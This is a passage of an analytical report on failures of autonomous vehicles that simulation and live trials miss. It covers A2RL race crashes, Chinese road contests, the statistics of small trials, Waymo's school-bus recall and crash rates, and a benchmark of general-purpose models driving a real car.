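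TUM won the final, but its car crashed in a duel. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, describe how the team had prepared. The team simulated the car's laser scanners, radar and cameras, as well as its mechanics, including brake and tyre temperatures. They had a test bench with the same computer as the car. Before each day at the track, they rehearsed every planned test in simulation. To simulate traffic, they ran several copies of their own software against one another.

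TUM's software uses a reference racing line to forecast what an opponent will do. If the opponent is 40% of the way from that line to the edge of the track and 5% slower than the reference speed, the forecast keeps both percentages constant. This is reasonable when every team wants the fastest lap. In the duel, the software forecast that its opponent would head for the inside of the bend, and it planned to follow the opponent through turns 6 and 7. The opponent braked earlier than forecast, and the cars collided.

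A small surprise is enough to cause such a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 70 metres per second, five metres apart, and the leader brakes at 15 metres per second squared, 0.3 seconds before the follower expects. When the follower starts to brake, the gap has shrunk by only 0.7 metres, but the follower is moving 4.5 metres per second faster than the leader. If it brakes just as hard as the leader, the difference in speed remains, and the cars touch about a second later. To avoid contact, the follower has to brake harder than the leader or steer around it.

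Racing TUM's software against copies of itself was unlikely to reveal this, because a copy tends to brake where the software predicts a car will brake. The simulator could have produced the crash if somebody had made an opponent brake early, so the team most likely never simulated that case. Before the final, the team simulated many overtaking situations with different settings to avoid a repeat, but it does not report re-running the crash itself.

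With eight teams, there are 56 ways to choose one team's car to lead and another's to follow. No team can simulate any of these pairings with only its own software, because each includes at least one rival's car. A team can write imitations of its rivals' software, but these will drive the way the team expects its rivals to drive. The rivals also change their software between sessions.

Emergencies add to the variety of behavior that a following car may meet. TUM's software has three responses to a fault. In a safe stop, the car slows down while it continues to plan its path. In an emergency stop, it follows the last safe path it stored and halts as fast as possible. In a hard emergency, it applies all its brakes and sets the steering straight. Other teams have written their own emergency responses.

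Unimore, the Modena university's team, had an emergency stop in the same season, which Lambertini and colleagues later recreated in their simulator. The car estimated its position from laser scans and motion sensors because GPS reception at Yas Marina was poor. When the motion data dropped out on the way into Turn 5, the position estimate drifted off the track. The software rejected the estimate and used only its model of the car to stop. The uncertainty threshold for a safety stop was 0.03 square metres, or a standard deviation of about 17 centimetres. The researchers describe setting it as a trade-off between losing a race to an unnecessary stop and risking a crash. A stop can also cause a crash if another car is close behind.

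For 2025, the league gave teams more chances to run against one another's software. In Phillips's *A2RL not aiming to rival F1 as AI series surprises motorsport*, the league's technical director, Nicola Palarchi, cites over 40 days on the track and four online simulated races among the teams. The organisers told RacingNews365 that they now expected a race to continue when a car stopped on the track. Simulated races between teams can expose differences in how rivals attack, defend and brake, but they show how a rival responds to a failed sensor only if someone simulates the failure.

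Six cars started the 2025 final. Unimore took the lead, then ran into the back of Constructor's car while lapping it, and both went off the track. tbreak, a technology site, reports the collision but no technical cause, so the failure can't be classified. Kinetiz, which had won the simulated series that year, finished fourth in the final, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore-UAE team wins autonomous car race in Italy on third attempt*. Because collisions decided places, that finish is weak evidence of how well the simulator ranked the teams.

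### Imola, September 2026

The league's first race outside the United Arab Emirates took place on 5 September 2026 at Imola, an Italian circuit with hills, narrow racing lines and little run-off space. Five teams entered identical cars for a 12-lap race. EVs & Beyond's *Five cars, no drivers* reports nine days of testing there, some of it in rain and hail. Il Messaggero's *A2RL* reports ten days, with a total of 38 laps on a wet track.

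The teams had also received a digital copy of the circuit before the race. ASPIRE says its simulation programme totalled more than 5,000 hours in 2025, but that figure includes copies of other circuits and predates the software that raced in September, so it doesn't measure how thoroughly anyone had rehearsed a race at Imola.

TUM's car went no further than the formation lap at Imola because its rear left brake seized, and a reset in the pits did not help. TUM has not explained the cause. If a part broke, this was not an AI failure. But software can also affect brakes. In 2024, TUM's controller applied light brake pressure during warm-up to heat the carbon brakes. No published account connects that practice with the seized brake.

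Unimore started from pole position, set the fastest lap and was leading late in the race, with PoliMOVE close behind. Martins (2026) reports in *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros* that Unimore's car then lost the data from its laser scanners and radar. It could no longer determine its position precisely enough to continue at speed, so it began a safety stop in the Rivazza corners, slowing at about 1 g. PoliMOVE's car detected the obstacle and started to swerve, but hit Unimore's car from behind. Kinetiz took the lead and won.

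Whether PoliMOVE could have avoided the crash depends on its distance and its delay. Martins puts it 1.5 seconds behind, while EVs & Beyond has it within a second of the leader throughout. Suppose that both cars are travelling at speed v and brake to a standstill at the same rate, on the same path. If the follower is T seconds behind and starts to brake τ seconds after the leader, the gap that remains when both have stopped is

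gap = v × (T − τ).

When the car ahead brakes, a car following one second behind avoids a collision if it is braking just as hard within one second. At 50 metres per second, with a delay of 0.4 seconds, it would stop with 30 metres to spare.

*Два беспилотных гоночных болида столкнулись на скорости 250 км/ч* (2026), a Russian report, calls the impact physically unavoidable because of the delays in detecting the other car, deciding, replanning and moving the controls. By the arithmetic above, that would be true only if the delays added up to more than the time between the cars, or if PoliMOVE's car could not brake as hard as Unimore's, which may happen when a car is already using most of its grip to corner. The report's impact speed of up to 250 km/h is probably too high for a collision in the middle of a corner, because it is almost exactly the highest speed any car reached in the race.

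Another possibility is that PoliMOVE's software detected the braking but did not classify it as a stop. Cars slow down for Rivazza on every lap, and 1 g of deceleration is gentle for these cars, since TUM's had reached about 2 g in 2024. For the first second or so, a safety stop there could look like an ordinary approach to the corner. PoliMOVE has not published its logs or described how its software forecasts opponents, so this is a guess.

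Engineers already knew that a car could lose track of its position and stop in a dangerous place. *RADAR-Based Safe Pull-Over of Autonomous Racing Cars in Localization Failure Scenarios* (2024) describes a controller for that situation, which uses radar to measure the distance to the trackside barrier and steers the car towards it, away from the racing line. The controller would not have worked at Imola, because the radar data was lost too. Laser scanners and radar can back each other up only if they fail independently, and nobody has published why both failed at once.

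Unimore's car could have passed a simulation with no other cars, even one that included the same loss of data, because its software detected the fault and stopped the car. The stop was dangerous only because another team's car was a second behind. On the available evidence, the collision was probably unsampled, since a multi-car simulator that can switch off sensors could in principle produce it. If PoliMOVE's delay came from its sensors or its computer, part of the failure may have been unmodelled.

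The official result omits most of this. Al Zaabi (2026), in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut*, lists PoliMOVE third, Unimore fourth and TUM fifth, but the finishing order alone does not show that only two cars finished.

### City streets and secret routes

Chinese contests test cars that customers can buy on city roads with a person at the wheel. In July 2025 the car site Dongchedi closed two stretches of road and put 26 models through nine staged situations. The cars and roads were real and only the children were dummies, although *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* (Davidson, 2025) calls the 234 runs simulations. At a roundabout, 11 cars hit child dummies that crossed between stationary scooters, and six kept circling because they could not find the exit. The best performer, a Tesla Model X,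 passed eight of the nine tests and clipped a reversing car in the other.

The 234 runs equal 26 cars times nine situations, so each car apparently attempted each situation once. One attempt is too few to rank cars that differ by a single pass. The failure of eleven cars in the same place is stronger evidence that the situation is hard for current systems. No manufacturer has published whether its software had passed a similar scene in simulation, so it isn't possible to tell which of these failures simulation missed.

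The Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, a university contest in Changshu, added road users that a simulator might not include. Xinhua's *China's intelligent vehicle challenge explores multi-agent embodied interaction* (2025) reports that 14 teams had to drive among humanoid and four-legged robots. The article names the winners but does not describe any failures.

A contest in Ningbo kept its route secret until the start. flyingpenguin's *2026 Buick GL7 Wins Driverless Contest, Tesla Falls to Ninth Place* quotes a Chinese report as saying that earlier contests had not hidden their routes, and that this one was 29 kilometres long, with 28 traffic lights and eight test points. According to the blog, nine cars needed a human to take over at one U-turn.

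Keeping the route secret prevents companies from rehearsing it. A company that knows the route can drive it many times, build a detailed map, train its network on the recordings and write a special rule for an awkward junction. Suppose a system mishandles one junction in twenty. On an unfamiliar route with 28 junctions, it should fail once or twice. If the company has rehearsed the route, its engineers can find and patch those failures beforehand, so the system can finish without an error but still mishandle one junction in twenty elsewhere.

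Some systems may already know roads on a hidden route, because the streets are public and a manufacturer with many customers in the city may have recordings of them. The organisers also tend to choose familiar kinds of difficulty, such as roundabouts and U-turns, which a company can practise elsewhere. They can use each secret route only once.

Live and simulated results are hard to compare when teams do not know the route in advance, because they cannot have tested their systems on the same U-turn in simulation. A failure there shows that the system did not generalise, but not that the simulator was wrong. To check the simulator, someone would have to reconstruct the U-turn in simulation afterwards and run the unchanged software through it. At Imola, by contrast, every team had practised on the circuit and on a digital copy of it, so an unfamiliar road is unlikely to explain what happened.

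Systems developed with heavy use of simulation can succeed on real streets. Awan (2026) reports in *WRD 3.0 secures fourth consecutive win in China's Urban Intelligent Driving Competition* that a system by WeRide and Bosch won the Wuhu round by more than 10 points, its fourth win in a row. WeRide credits a cycle of simulation and real driving data, but without the losing systems' simulated scores it is impossible to tell whether simulation predicted the result. According to the flyingpenguin blog, which gives no source, the Ningbo winner had practised the U-turn ten million times in simulation.

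### How many incidents meet the standard

None of the 14 failures since 2007 described here meets the paired-test standard, which requires a pass in simulation, a live failure in the same situation and a traced cause. This count treats the U-turn in Ningbo and the child dummies at the roundabout as one failure each, and the stop and the collision at Imola as two separate failures.

Five of the 14 are suggestive, because a team member explained the mechanism in enough detail to show what a simulation would have needed.

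| Incident | What connects it to simulation or earlier tests | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and Cornell, 2007 | A simulator with perfect object positions has no phantom obstacles | Part unmodelled, part unsampled |
| Roborace, 2020 | The team had not seen the invalid value in testing | Unsampled |
| Middleware freeze, Indianapolis | The fault arose in message timing on the car | Unmodelled if the simulator lacked that timing |
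| TUM's duel, 2024 | The team had simulated races against copies of its own software | Unsampled |
| Unimore's stop, 2024 | The team recreated the fault afterwards | Unsampled |

The last two cases, TUM's and Unimore's, come closest. TUM had simulated multi-car racing before its crash but did not publish a replay of the crash, while Unimore published a replay but no simulated pass from before the race.

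The other nine are weaker evidence. In five, a team or a reporter named a faulty part or a programming error but did not explain how it arose. Nobody has published a technical cause for the remaining four: the 2025 collision, PoliMOVE's crash at Imola and the two sets of failures on Chinese roads.

Seven of the 14 failures began with a sensor, a connection, a brake or a bad message between programs rather than a poor driving decision. Most of these faults fall in the sensing and execution layers, where a simulator often has fewer imperfections than a real car. They are failures of the vehicle as a whole, and some would have stopped any driving software.

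The league could recreate the Imola collision in simulation as a paired test. It has a digital copy of the circuit, and Unimore and PoliMOVE have the software that raced. The organisers could run both programs together, cut off the leader's laser and radar data at Rivazza, and repeat this with PoliMOVE at different distances behind. If the collision recurred, it would have been an unsampled failure. If PoliMOVE's car stopped in time on every run, the next step would be to compare its simulated delays and braking with the logs from the real race.

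## What live trials miss

A crash at a live event is evidence that something is wrong with a car, but a run without a crash is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Kinetiz's 12-lap win at Imola makes it unlikely that its car fails every few laps, but it is almost no evidence about failures that happen once in a thousand laps.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, its chance of getting through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

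p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A robot that completes nine runs out of nine could have a failure rate of up to 28%. After 100 successful runs the limit is about 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Even in the best case, where nobody dies, a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human one, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

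For more common events, the required mileage is manageable. The same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries after 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months of driving, and the human rate of reported crashes after 1.6 million miles without one, or about one month.

Competition organisers can reply that they aren't trying to certify a system's death rate. A small trial is good at finding frequent faults. A fault that occurs in one run out of four has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in nine runs, while one that occurs in one out of a hundred has a 9% chance. Passing nine runs is therefore not enough to approve a system, though failures in those runs can be enough to reject it.

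Another reply is that nobody starts from total ignorance. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher argues that the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence developers already had from their other precautions. If earlier evidence makes it 90% likely that a car's death rate is a tenth of the rate for human drivers, and 10% likely that it is ten times that rate, then twenty million miles without a death raise the 90% to about 99%. If the 10% possibility is instead that the car is twice as deadly as human drivers, the same miles raise the 90% only to 93%. The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions, and the researcher agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

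### Comparing teams on nine runs each

Small numbers of trials also make it hard to tell which of two systems is better. In the 2022 BARN final, UT Austin succeeded in 8 of its 9 counted trials, Virginia in 4 and Temple in 2. Fisher's exact test measures how likely a difference at least this large would be if two teams were equally good.

UT Austin and Temple had 10 successes in 18 trials between them. If the teams were equally good, every way of distributing those 10 successes over the 18 trials would be equally likely, and there are 43,758 ways. In 324 of them UT Austin gets exactly 8, and in another 9 it gets all 9. Doubling the total of 333, to include results as lopsided in Temple's favour, gives

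p = 666 / 43,758 ≈ 0.015.

A difference this large would therefore arise by chance about once in 66 contests. The same calculation gives a p of 0.13 for UT Austin against Virginia and 0.62 for Virginia against Temple. The final was good evidence that the winner was better than the last-placed team, but it could not reliably separate either from the team in the middle. Multiplying each p by three, a cautious correction for comparing three pairs, raises the lowest to 0.046.

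The test assumes that the trials are independent and that all of them count, but neither is true here. Each team had three counted trials on each of three courses, and a robot that gets stuck at one corner will probably get stuck there again. Xiao and colleagues also counted only each team's best three trials out of up to five per course, so a team could fail twice on a course without lowering its score. A robot that fails half the time and uses all five trials on each course will on average succeed in 76% of its counted trials, and it has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all nine.

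Selecting which trials count makes the comparison between UT Austin and Temple less certain. Suppose both teams used all five trials on every course. Temple then succeeded in exactly 2 of 15, because any further success would have counted. UT Austin must have had three counted successes on two courses and two on the other, so its total was between 8 and 12. The p-value is 0.05 if it was 8 and 0.0007 if it was 12. Publishing the result of every trial would have resolved this uncertainty without any more trials.

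More runs make it easier to tell whether one robot is more reliable than another. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a robot that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, organisers need about 200 runs of each. That many runs is realistic for a robot moving at walking pace, but much less so for a race car.

### Repeatability, hardware faults and human intervention

Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, report a road trial that bears on several other objections. They fitted a Volkswagen van with a modified version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and ran it on the same suburban route of up to 9.9 kilometres on four consecutive days in September 2025. The van completed 236 kilometres in 26 rides, and a safety driver or remote operator took control 30 times, or once every 7.9 kilometres.

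| Main cause | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Perception: lost track of an object | 8 |
| Perception: misread a traffic light | 4 |
| Planning: stuck behind vehicles stopped in the lane | 6 |
| Planning: did not allow for hidden traffic | 2 |
| Over-cautious safety driver | 6 |
| Connection between software and vehicle | 3 |
| Localisation: position drifted by about two metres | 1 |

Live trials are hard to repeat because light, weather and traffic change from run to run. Six of the van's rides had no disengagements and the worst had three, although the route and software were the same. Chance alone would produce about that much variation. At an average of 1.15 disengagements per ride, about eight rides in 26 should have none, and fewer than one should have more than three. If two teams had entered identical vans in a contest with one ride each, one could have finished with no disengagements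 and the other with three.

Organisers can reduce the problem by giving each team several rides and alternating the teams, so that a rain shower or radio interference is less likely to affect only one of them. Although the crowd and lighting that may have caused the small robots to fail in 2018 made the contest less repeatable, some of this variation is useful because it can expose real weaknesses, such as a robot working only in one kind of light.

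Hardware faults can end a run without revealing anything about the driving software. The van's software lost its connection to the vehicle three times. Twice the van was steering, and it nearly hit the edge of the road. The third time it was waiting at a traffic light, and only a full restart would have restored the connection.

Whether such faults should count depends on what the trial is for. A bad connection endangers a passenger as much as a bad plan does, so a test of the vehicle should include all 30 disengagements. A test of the driving software might include only the 21 due to perception, planning and localisation, or one every 11.2 kilometres. The risk is that testers will choose what to exclude after seeing the results. Seegert and colleagues left out two further rides because the van's laser-based object detection wasn't working. That is reasonable when judging the software, but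 a van that cannot detect objects is also one of the most dangerous faults a road test could reveal. Testers can avoid disputes over exclusions by publishing their rules before the trial starts.

Safety precautions also keep the worst cases out of live trials. Organisers don't send a real child in front of a car, and a safety driver takes over before a mistake becomes a crash, so nobody sees what the system would have done. Seegert and colleagues studied the van's logs and concluded that it had been driving safely and legally before six of the 30 interventions, so a count of disengagements partly measures how nervous the driver was.

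Simulation can partly show what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Testers can load the positions and speeds recorded just before the takeover, then let the software continue in the simulator. The result is only as reliable as the simulator, but the simulated part lasts a few seconds and starts from a real situation.

### Contests that reward risk

A race gives teams reasons to drive in ways that no taxi company would. Suppose a cautious setting finishes 95% of races but wins only 20%, while a fast setting crashes in 40% and wins 50%. A team that wants the prize should choose the fast one. If its car crashes, the crash reflects the team's choice of setting as well as its software. Rules can strengthen this incentive. In 2022, a BARN team that had succeeded three times on a course could take risks in its last two trials without penalty.

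Organisers can change the incentives by counting every trial and penalising crashes more than slow finishes. They may not want to remove the risk, because driving near the limit reveals faults sooner. An intermittent delay that would go unnoticed for months in a city car can make a race car crash on its first afternoon.

The other common complaint is that the courses do not resemble roads. A race circuit has no pedestrians, traffic lights or parked vans, and few cars have to drive through narrow gaps between cardboard boxes. Failure rates in a contest therefore can't be used to infer failure rates in a city. However, the same cause can produce failures in both places, even if at different rates. The missing check for invalid numbers that sent a Roborace car into the pit wall would be a defect in any car, whereas a robot's tendency to graze boxes with three centimetres to spare may never matter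 on a street.

### What longer exposure on roads adds

Road driving exposes a system to ordinary situations that contest organisers don't think to stage. The van in the 236-kilometre test got stuck behind stationary vehicles because its software could not tell a parked car from one waiting in a queue. The van also lost track of a bus directly ahead and began to accelerate towards it.

A high success rate at each traffic light can still mean frequent failures per trip. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. But the full route has 13 lights, and the chance of passing all of them is 0.987 to the power of 13, or about 85%, so a human would need to step in at a light on roughly one trip in seven. Seegert and colleagues estimate that the software misread fewer than 1% of camera frames, which would look like an excellent result on a benchmark.

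The paper on the van trial presents its disengagement rate as evidence of a gap between simulation and reality, because the rate is far higher than the one in an earlier simulation-based study of Autoware. The comparison is weak because the earlier study estimated crashes, and most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. The van's failures were also not matched with simulated tests, so any classification of them is tentative. A row of parked cars is easy to simulate, so the six cases of getting stuck probably involved situations that simulation could have covered but had not sampled. Losing track of the bus may have depended on details of real laser returns that a simulator leaves out.

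The road test covered only one route, in the daytime, in nothing worse than light rain. Because it recorded only thirty disengagements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 5.5 kilometres to one every 11.7.

*100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car* (Zheng, 2026) describes a longer trial in Queensland, Australia. Zheng and colleagues drove a Tesla Model Y every day for more than 100 days with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. They recorded over 500 safety-critical events and intervened at least once on every trip.

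Many of the problems were local and recurring. The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. The researchers had to intervene in more than 90% of cases involving time-restricted speed limits, such as those near schools. The car once obeyed a school limit in the evening. At a railway crossing, Zheng braked hard because the car might otherwise have stopped on the tracks behind another vehicle.

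The total of 500 is hard to interpret. It includes events that only revealed an important limitation, and the article gives no distance, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with other cars or human drivers. Tesla also requires a human to supervise the system, which makes an intervention less serious than it would be in a driverless car. The recurring failures are more useful than the total. A car that weaves at the same bridge almost every day gives engineers a repeatable case. A race or a single demonstration drive would probably not have included that bridge.

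### Stopped school buses in Austin

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis, the largest such fleet in the US, failed in a way that probably no competition would have found. In Austin, they repeatedly drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, in some cases after stopping first. Texas drivers must stop for such buses.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified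 the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

A live trial in July 2025 could not have found this fault because the software that caused it did not exist yet. Companies can rerun simulated tests for every release, but they cannot easily repeat a month of live trials.

The fault was also rare. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo saying that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week. Assuming 2,000 a week, the 12 citations over seven weeks came from about 14,000 encounters, or roughly one in 1,200. At that rate, nine staged encounters would have had less than a 1% chance of revealing the fault, and a 95% chance would have required about 3,500. This is a rough estimate, since citations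 miss some violations and the fault may have been much more common in particular situations. If testers had known which situations, they could have staged them. A simulator could probably have produced the fault, because it was in the car's reasoning and not in its sensors or brakes. The recall report gives no simulation results for the August release, so it is unclear whether the failure never came up in simulation or came up and went unnoticed.

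At least four violations came after the update, according to CBS News. The Austin school district's overall count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Neither a simulation of the driving software alone nor a competition that bans outside help would have revealed this failure, because neither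 includes a remote assistant who might give the wrong answer.

It is still unclear whether the fix worked. In November 2026 NHTSA began a review of 2,895 Waymo cars and said that most of the incidents had happened after the company finished the update, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

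Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and points out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so Waymo's 24 violations cannot be compared with that figure without knowing how many buses each group encountered.

### Fewer crashes per mile

Crash statistics for the same company look much better. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries.

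Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in the study period (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). They would have about 64 crashes over that distance at Waymo's rate and about 203 at the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that a few million miles would be enough to detect a difference this large. However, 50 million miles is too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Human drivers would cause an average of about half a death over that distance at the national rate, so it would not be surprising if a car no safer than a person caused none.

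A fair comparison with human drivers also required a lot of judgement. Walford (2026), in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, explains that people leave around half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers removed duplicate records, then about a quarter of the remaining reports, including some in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They then decided, case by case, which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Too strict a standard for Waymo's crashes would make the company look safer than it was, but it would have had to exclude about two-thirds of the crashes that belonged in the count to eliminate Waymo's whole advantage.

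The crash figures are compatible with the school-bus violations because the study ends in 2024, before the faulty release. Even a fleet-wide crash study of late 2025 would have left the violations out, because none of them caused a collision.

Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

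### How regulators combine the tests

Since each kind of test misses different failures, regulators ask for several. WP.29, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules, describes one combination in its guidelines for validating automated driving systems. Assessors start from a catalogue of traffic scenarios. Manufacturers run large numbers of these in simulation, and must show that the simulator is credible by comparing its results with physical tests. The vehicle goes through a smaller set of scenarios on a test track and also drives on public roads. Assessors also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles after sale and report what it finds.

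UN Regulation No. 157 is a binding rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It already requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes, track tests with hazards such as a stationary obstacle and another car cutting in, and a drive in real traffic.

The school-bus failures show what each part could contribute. If the catalogue includes a stopped school bus, a manufacturer can simulate thousands of versions for every software release, which gives it the best chance of catching a fault like the one in August 2025. Running a few of those versions on a track, with a real bus and a dummy child, would show whether the car recognises the lights and whether it responds as it did in simulation. During a short road test, the car would probably not encounter a loading school bus. An audit could examine what happens when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. Monitoring would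 have to find any remaining faults, as it did in Austin, but only after the cars had driven past real buses.

Monitoring also depends on good data. In the United States, companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain however much testing a company did before launch, so they recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

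California's treatment of Waymo is an example of such revision. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company stopped its freeway service in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. In the autumn, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways but let them continue on other streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo could use simulation to test thousands of layouts of cones, signs and closed lanes. But the June recall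 did not prevent the new incidents, so the department has good reason to ask for live runs through staged construction zones as well.

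## General-purpose models given control of a real machine

Waymo's engineers know that their software will drive cars, so they can build a simulator for that job. Developers of a general-purpose model don't train it for any single task, and they cannot know what machines its users will connect to it. In September 2026 three researchers connected four such models to a car. To their knowledge, the resulting benchmark, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), is the first in which general-purpose models must drive a real car. The models were Grok 4.6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. All four read images as well as text, and the researchers think that probably none was specifically trained to drive.

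### The car, the tools and the course

The car was a 2022 Toyota Corolla with a small computer on the windscreen. The computer ran a modified version of openpilot, which turned the model's commands into steering, acceleration and braking but made no driving decisions. Each model ran on a laptop inside a coding application (Codex for the OpenAI models, Claude Code for Fable, Cursor for Grok) and had three tools:

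- `observe` returns a narrow and a wide camera image, with the car's speed, its steering and the time left on the current command.
- `set_motion` takes a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of up to 3.5 metres per second, a duration of 5 to 60 seconds and a short reason for the command.
- `stop_now` brakes at once.

A new command replaces the current one. If none arrives before the current command expires, the car brakes. Until then, the car keeps moving while the model generates its next command.

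The 127-metre course ran through an empty car park between lines of small cones, with one left turn, two right turns and a finish zone of blue cones. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake and ended an attempt when the car left the course or was about to hit something. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation. After a failure, the operator asked the model to reflect on what had gone wrong before the next attempt.

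Progress is the furthest distance along the centre line that the car reached while within four metres of it, as a share of the 127 metres.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median time from last tool call to new command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | **100%** | not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

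Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command and stopped the car there itself. The researchers expect a person would need well under a minute. Astra drove 134.7 metres on that attempt, which *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (Walford, 2026) gives as the length of the course. The other ten attempts ended with the safety driver braking, and the car hit no obstacles.

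The progress score depends on how wide a model is allowed to swing. Astra's first attempt swung up to 5.4 metres wide before recovering, and would score 17% instead of 49% under a three-metre limit. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, so Sol's 6% measures only how it handled one corner.

### Misread cones and early commitment

At the first corner, a diagonal line of cones marked one edge of the lane. The models misjudged which side of the line the lane was on, which contributed to all eight failures there. After its second attempt, Fable wrote that the line was "the lane's left edge, not its right edge." Sol steered between green cones on its left and red ones on its right, as if the colours marked the sides of a channel, but they had no meaning on this course.

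A tester might be able to find this failure without a moving car, by showing a model one recorded camera image and asking where the lane is (an open-loop test). If the model gave the same wrong answer, the failure would be one that earlier tests had not sampled.

The two attempts that ended around the halfway point failed for a different reason. Both models read the scene roughly correctly but committed to a plan too early. On its first attempt, Astra judged that the car was lined up, straightened the wheel and raised the requested speed to 1.5 metres per second. It then steered fully right for the next turn, too late to make it. On its third attempt, Fable reached the same turn and set the steering to only 30%, with a requested speed of 1.2 metres per second.

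The car's steering limits left little room for such mistakes. A request for 100% steering typically produced a turning radius of about 16 metres. At 30%, the same geometry gives a radius of roughly 40 metres, far too wide for turning into an aisle 27 metres long.

The instructions to the models may have made this worse. The instructions listed a 90-degree turn at full steering and 1 metre per second as taking about 60 seconds, but with a 16-metre radius it takes about 25. After its second attempt, Fable noted that the car had turned far more than it expected and decided to use 30% steering as its default. On its third attempt, it used full steering at the first corner but 30% at the turn where it failed.

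### Thinking while the car moves

The Corolla moved at about walking pace, but it travelled a median of around 4 metres between the capture of the last image Astra had seen and Astra's next command taking effect. Because of Astra's slow reasoning, the car acted on information about as out of date, in metres travelled, as that of a race car at 252 km/h with a 50-millisecond delay.

Fable avoided driving on old images by letting the car stop while it generated a response. The car moved for only 15% of Fable's second attempt and 27% of its third. But stopping makes steering slower, because openpilot doesn't turn the wheels until the car is rolling. The steering took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a change when the car started from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when it was already moving.

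The models could have avoided both problems by sending each new command before the previous one expired. Astra did this for 4 of its 30 follow-up commands and Sol for 1 of 6. Fable and Grok never did. On Grok's second attempt, the last command came 17 seconds after the last image, by which time the car had rolled 7.4 metres.

A simulator that pauses until the driving program responds would hide all of these failures, however long Fable took. To reproduce them, testers would have to keep the simulated clock running and use each model's real response times.

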